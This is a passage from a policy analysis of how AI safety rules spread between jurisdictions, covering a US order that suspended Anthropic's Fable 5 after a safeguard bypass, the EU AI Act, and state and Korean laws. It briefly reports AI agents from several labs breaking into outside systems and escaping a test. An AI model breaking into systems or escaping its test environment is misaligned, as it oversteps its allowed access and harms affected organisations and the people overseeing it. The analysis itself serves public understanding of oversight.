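The Commerce Department has since used another test that doesn't depend on location alone. In November its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China, and requires them to check who owns each customer. Data centres can do this because they have relatively few customers of that size.

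The June order also left little room for mistakes. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Italy let OpenAI rely on a box in which ChatGPT users declared their age. Anthropic could probably have added a similar box for citizenship within hours, but trusting users' answers would have been rash given the threatened penalties. A complete shutdown also gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington, though there is no evidence that Anthropic chose it for that purpose.

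### The new classifier

The worldwide shutdown was a crude safety measure, and the negotiations that followed produced a more useful one. Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a small AI system that acts as a safety filter. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it flags a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

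Anthropic restored Fable 5 globally and described one set of safeguards for all users. A programmer in Brazil therefore faces more mistaken refusals because of an order from Washington, and also gets whatever protection the classifier provides.

Anthropic could in principle have limited this service-level change to some users. But the government was worried about foreign attackers, and filtering only foreign users would again have raised the problem of identifying them.

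The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only one technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control agency, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that does such work.

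Anthropic also promised to give the American government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses, and supply staff and computing capacity for testing. Frenkel and Swanson quote Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which reserves the right to reconsider if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The testing may benefit users in every country, but only the American government gets the promised access.

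### Was the order justified?

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. Its later tests found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also prompted Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* added that no provider can make a model impossible to bypass, so withdrawing a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

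More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the restrictions. The order also took the models away from allies who wanted them for defence. The European Commission had only recently gained access, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had itself warned that Fable 5 without its safeguards "could be misused to cause serious damage". An official told Axios that the government left other models alone because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration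 had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

This argument has some merit, because a gap in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same gap in a weak one if someone finds a way to widen it. Anthropic's comparison shows that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless enough, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker might have obtained a month later. Still, the government published no evidence that the gap led to anything worse. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to these models and what test he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. The government has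 a stronger case for being able to stop a release quickly than for stopping this one, and Anthropic says it supports such a power if a law sets out a fair process.

### An order that worked despite weak legal grounds

The export agency had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, isn't an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the agency's website, and calls a licence requirement for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

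In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible and explained that it worked so quickly because the agency can send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a regulation normally needs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, when the models had already been offline for eleven days.

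Anthropic obeyed within hours. It had strong reason to, since its executives, most of its business and its planned stock-market listing were all within the government's reach. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the risk of another shutdown could put off investors. 4chan, by contrast, could ignore Ofcom's fines because it has nothing to lose in Britain.

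A developer's home government can often get it to restrict access to a model without a formal order. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos after American officials requested it, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's competitors now have more reason to comply with such requests because they have seen what may follow a refusal.

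### What a small jurisdiction could copy

A small country can write a rule that doesn't depend on where users are. It could forbid a provider from serving its citizens wherever they live, or from serving anyone who works for a particular government. It can also act overnight, as Italy did against ChatGPT in 2023.

However, speed alone doesn't make the effect worldwide. A company with only a few hours to comply uses the crudest measure that is sufficient. OpenAI used a geofence in Italy, but a geofence wasn't enough for Anthropic, and its next available option was to shut the model off everywhere.

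A small country usually lacks the kind of authority behind the American order. Anthropic's managers are subject to American law and could face prosecution in the United States. A small country may have power over a provider's local office or a data centre that runs the model, but the provider can close the office or move the work elsewhere. But a small country that is home to a leading developer would have much of Washington's power, at least until the developer moved.

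The size of the banned group matters too. If Fable 5 earned a third of its revenue abroad, as Anthropic did in 2025, shutting it down everywhere cost about three times as much as the order required, not counting foreigners living in America. For a country that supplies 1% of revenue, a worldwide shutdown would cost a hundred times as much as a shutdown only in that country. The actual losses were smaller because customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but a small country would still find it much harder to get the same response.

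### Why the same rule from a small state would lead to a geofence

Suppose New Zealand ordered Anthropic to block all New Zealand citizens, including the many in Australia, from using a new model starting at midnight. Anthropic still couldn't verify nationality. It would probably block connections, phone numbers and payment cards from New Zealand and leave the model available everywhere else. New Zealanders in Sydney could keep using it, which would breach the order.

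New Zealand could object, but it would struggle to collect a penalty in the United States. Even its own judges might accept the geofence, as the Australian judge did in X's case. Anthropic would risk little by complying only partly with the rule, whereas in June it risked US criminal charges.

If New Zealand instead copied the American wording and barred all foreigners worldwide from using the model, Anthropic would have even less reason to comply fully. New Zealand has no obvious claim to decide whether a Texan may use a model that runs in Virginia. Anthropic would most likely withdraw the model from New Zealand, so that nobody could export it from there, and ignore the rest of the ban.

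Small countries could more easily copy what Amazon did. Amazon had no regulatory power, but its researchers found a weakness, and the fix reached users worldwide. A public testing institute in a small country could do similar work, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic has also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses. A developer that accepts a weakness is real has little reason to fix it in only one country.

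But Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive could speak to the treasury secretary the same day. Anthropic considered the finding minor and built the new classifier only after the US government had stopped it from selling the model. A developer might also tell a small country's institute that its finding was minor, and the institute would then need to persuade Washington.

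## Which frontier safety rules can spread from a small jurisdiction

New Zealand couldn't have stopped Fable 5 worldwide, but it could pass a law on how developers test, secure and supervise their most capable models. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea already have such laws. Of the four, only South Korea is a market an American developer could perhaps leave without serious loss. The other three matter to small countries because their laws determine what developers already have to do, and therefore what another government could require without adding much work.

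### The laws as they stood in December 2026

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

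The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so a fine imposed on Anthropic in 2027 could reach $1 billion.

California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, and the state's financial regulator can add further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

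South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the country.

| Law | In force | Which developers have the heaviest duties | Incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁵ operations | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
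| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations | Keep a system for monitoring and responding to them | 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines for at least the first year |

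### Who signed the European code

The AI Act gives little detail on how to test a model or what to report. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. Developers that don't sign the code must show another way that they comply with the Act.

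The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

There is little evidence that the code or the American laws changed what these companies do worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and Google followed in May 2024, before any of the four laws applied. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California, but said the law formalised practices it already followed.

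The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is more optimistic. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but not that they have changed anything. Most of them also use AI rather than develop frontier models.

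The best example of a worldwide effect is a voluntary agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which South Korea hosted with Britain, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published their first frameworks that month. The deadline very probably determined at least when they published, and a framework covers a company's models wherever it sells them. But the companies chose their own risk limits, and nobody could penalise those that missed the deadline.

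The AI Office may soon produce better evidence. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers could show what changed and when, but they would be less useful for showing why, because both companies had good reasons to tighten their testing after such incidents regardless of the law.

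### Nine requirements compared

The ratings below are estimates based on how developers build and supply their models.

| Requirement | Could a developer comply in one country only? | Cost elsewhere | Could a small regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | No, since everyone gets the same model | Low, unless a bad result blocks the release | Partly, if the developer gives it special access |
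| Published safety framework | Hardly, since anyone can read it | Low | It can check the text but not the practice |
| Incident reports | Yes | Low | Only if victims or employees also report |
| Security of the weights | No | High for the strongest protection | Not without inspecting the sites |
| Oversight of models used inside the company | No | Moderate, because it slows research | No |
| Changes to training | No, except for data sorted by people's country | From almost nothing to very high | Only indirectly, from the model's answers |
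| Misuse filters | Yes | Depends on how many harmless requests they block | Yes, with test requests |
| Age checks | Yes | High | Yes, with test accounts |
| Notices | Yes | Almost nothing | Yes |

Filters, age checks and notices are the easiest measures for a small regulator to check, but also the easiest for a developer to limit to one country. Changes to security, internal oversight and training affect people everywhere, but a regulator can hardly see them from outside the company. Requirements for safety tests and frameworks are the most promising for a small country, because the developer does the work once and anyone in the world can read the results.

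### Tests, frameworks and incident reports

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer gives a model tasks such as breaking into a practice network or correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus, and compares the results with a limit it set beforehand. Testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because otherwise they measure the safeguards instead of the capability. A regulator with only the public version will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do.

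Even the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With the same number of staff per resident, New Zealand would employ less than half a person. A small country would do better to study other people's tests closely and run a few of its own on something it knows well, such as whether safeguards work in its own language.

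A published framework is easy to require because the large developers already have one. California's SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. A small country could copy that clause and enforce the developer's standard without writing its own. But the developer can lower that standard. California requires it to publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons, but doesn't forbid the change.

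A jurisdiction can require incident reports and still not receive them. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Soares reports that OpenAI also failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

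Malaysia can miss reports, just as the EU can. A small regulator could guard against this by requiring its own hospitals, banks and network operators to report attacks that seem to involve AI agents, and comparing their reports with the developers'. To get the developers' reports, it would need to require developers to report to it directly or reach an agreement with California, because SB 53 exempts California's copies from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters.

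### Security, internal use and training

A thief who copies the weights from one data centre has the whole model, so securing only the data centres that serve one country would not protect it. If a small country demanded better security for copies on its territory, the developer could comply by keeping no copies there and serving the country's users from a neighbouring one. The strongest protection also slows a developer's own research, because fewer employees can work with the weights directly. No developer would accept that to keep 1% of its sales unless it already wanted the protection.

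A small jurisdiction would also struggle to check what a company says about the models it uses internally. SB 53 makes large developers send California confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, but California has jurisdiction over most of these companies' offices and staff. A small country could ask for a copy, but it would have little way to find out whether the company had been honest unless an employee told it.

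The burden of a change to training depends on what the developer must leave out. OpenAI accepted masking personal details but not losing whole forums. Excluding a narrow set of dangerous documents might be as small a burden as masking was. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text on dangerous biology and found no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities. It was also harder to teach these models the missing material later, though they could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt. The largest model had only about seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the burden at full scale is less certain.

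### Filters, age checks and notices

A developer will usually apply a misuse filter everywhere if nearly everything it blocks is an attack, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. If much of what the filter blocks is legitimate use, the developer has a reason to keep it local. Age checks will usually stay local, as OpenAI's did in Italy.

A notice inside a file spreads further than one on a screen because it stays in the file when someone in Texas sends a picture to Paris, unless someone strips it out. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on such marks, 高 reports, and OpenAI has extended its marking to audio. But OpenAI began attaching such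 data to images in early 2024, so the EU duty can't explain why it started.

### Three demands from a country with 1% of revenue

Suppose a country supplies 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, so the country would bring in $800 million a year. Losing that would cancel out about two days of growth at the rate Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose between the second and third quarters of 2026. The figures below are revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller because Anthropic would save the computing cost.

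The country first demands a published test report for each new model. Anthropic already has to publish one for California and send a longer one to the EU. Adapting an existing report might take a few employees and cost perhaps $1 million a year, so Anthropic would almost certainly comply, and anyone could read the result. The report would improve safety elsewhere only if it contained something new, such as tests in the country's language. Anthropic might refuse if the country wanted details that would help attackers, or the right to approve the model before release. If Anthropic withdrew from the country over an ordinary report, its fear of setting a precedent would matter much more than we assumed in the cost comparison.

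Next, suppose the country demands a stricter misuse filter, which blocks enough harmless requests to drive away 0.2% of sales, and that a separate version for the country costs $5 million a year. Applying the filter everywhere else would lose about $158 million a year, so Anthropic would limit it to that country. A worldwide filter would be cheaper only if it cost less than one dollar in every 16,000 of sales outside the country, and almost any filter that customers notice would cost more.

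The prediction would fail if the country's researchers found a serious weakness that Anthropic agreed was real, if they supplied a filter that made far fewer mistakes, or if larger markets already required most of the change.

Finally, the country demands that Anthropic wait six months before releasing its next model. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, a worldwide delay would cost $4 billion and a delay in that country alone would cost $40 million. Anthropic would release the model on time everywhere else, which could leave the country's people less safe. An attacker abroad could use the new model to find flaws in a local hospital's software months before the hospital's security staff could use it to find and fix them.

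Only much larger forces would change this outcome. The American government could order a delay, as it ordered the suspension of Fable 5. Enough other governments could adopt the same waiting period to cover most of Anthropic's sales. The developers might also want a common delay. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The developers might then borrow the wording of a small country's law, but their agreement would be what caused the delay.

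### Harm from unreleased, foreign and open-weight models

Most of these rules apply when a company offers a model to customers, but a model can do damage before then. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies in the same way. Withdrawing a model from a country's market can't protect that country from a test run in California.

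The EU is still working out how far its AI Act reaches. The Commission says the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But the Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December and that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly. That seems the stronger reading if the tested model is a version of one already on sale in Europe, but it is harder to defend if the model has never been offered there.

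A small country has an even weaker claim over a laboratory abroad. It may do better with ordinary law, since breaking into a local company's computers is usually a crime or a civil wrong even if the attacker is in another country. The laboratory would probably answer that it never meant the agent to escape. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels quoted by Soares, asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the laboratory did to prevent the escape. A court would learn more than most regulators have if it asked for the laboratory's test plans.

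Open-weight models are harder to regulate. If a developer withdraws one from a country, people there can still download a copy elsewhere, and someone with modest computing power can often retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The regulator can stop domestic companies from offering an unsafe model to the public, but it can't stop a criminal from running one privately, at home or abroad.

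A rule on open weights is therefore useful before publication, when the developer can still test the model, leave dangerous material out of training or decide not to publish. The rule must bind the developer, so it usually has to come from the developer's home country or a market it is unwilling to lose. Most small countries are left with defence, which means repairing vulnerable software and checking orders of dangerous biological material on the assumption that malicious people already have capable models.

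### How small countries can gain weight

Rules spread most easily when they copy a law that developers already follow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the state's SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The final text closely follows California's law, with additions on incidents, ownership and supervision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A small country could accept the documents developers already produce under these laws and set its own penalty for false ones. Each government that did so would make it a little riskier for a developer to mislead the others.

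Copying can also weaken a law. When New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law, it cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

Regulators that investigate together save work and put more of a company's customers at stake. If compliance has a cost per user, extending a rule to the rest of the world costs 99 times as much as complying in one country with 1% of users. For five such countries together, it costs 19 times as much, and for twenty, four times. But the regulators have to make the same demand. Four Canadian privacy authorities shared an investigation and reached different conclusions because each applied its own law.

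Governments can share test results more easily than they can adopt identical laws, since they can use the same evidence under different rules. Singapore has helped lead joint tests by public AI safety institutes from several countries, including tests of models in different languages. A developer can more easily dismiss a finding as minor when it comes from one small institute than when five others have reproduced it. Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. An institute that serves many small countries could do some of that checking for all of them.

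Governments can also set conditions as customers. A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that hasn't been independently tested, without having to prove a violation or collect a fine. The condition will spread if it concerns the model and the developer wants to sell the same model to other ministries. If it concerns where data is stored or how the service answers patients, the developer will apply it only to that ministry's contract.

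A few small countries have more influence over AI developers through the data centres they host than through their customers. A country with cheap electricity and quick permits could require inspections of how operators protect the model weights stored there. The developer can choose another site before it builds, so the burden of inspections must be smaller than the benefit of the location. The country has more leverage once the developer has spent billions on the buildings, but a government that adds surprise conditions at that stage will struggle to attract the next investor.

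Agreements let small governments meet developers that might otherwise ignore them. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and France joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes their agreement to look for dangerous abilities in the strongest models and alert one another to serious incidents. Early warning of an incident may help Finland more than a fine it could not collect.

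Signatories to the Paris Call promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Seoul promises at least had a deadline, so anyone could see who had missed it. The Paris signatories could fix part of the problem by agreeing on when companies must send a warning and what it must contain.

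Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could cover the developers that matter most, but their governments would have to agree to it. Most small countries aren't members. They would have more influence if they offered a tested reporting form or a set of shared evaluations than if they only asked for strong wording.

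### The case against acting alone

Critics of national rules worry first about fragmentation. If fifty governments each define an incident differently, a developer's safety staff could be filling in forms when they should be stopping an attack. President Trump made a similar complaint about "50 discordant" state laws in his executive order of December 2025 (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The thresholds in the American laws at least spare small developers the heaviest duties.

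People in a small country may also lose access. A rule that keeps a model out for six months denies it to everyone there, including doctors, programmers and security staff, and the benefits they lose are easier to overlook than an accident. Crum cites Gikay, a scholar who fears that the AI Act could drive innovation out of Europe. The risk is greater for a country without a large market to bring developers back.

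Bad rules can also spread. The thresholds in all four laws depend on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes a poor guide to danger once developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. If forty countries copied the same threshold, each would have to amend its own law. A small country's mistake may also go unnoticed for longer, because few researchers study its laws.

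These are good reasons to avoid delays, unusual filters and new reporting formats, but much weaker reasons to avoid a law that accepts a report the developer has already written for California or the EU, requires a local contact and punishes false statements. Such a law creates almost no extra work, gives developers no sensible reason to leave, and can change when the California or EU rules do.

Waiting for a global agreement also has drawbacks, because such agreements tend to draw on rules that somebody has already tried. New York could copy California only because California had acted first. A small country can try a better incident-reporting form within a year, publish what went wrong, and drop the form if it fails. If it works, a larger government can copy it.
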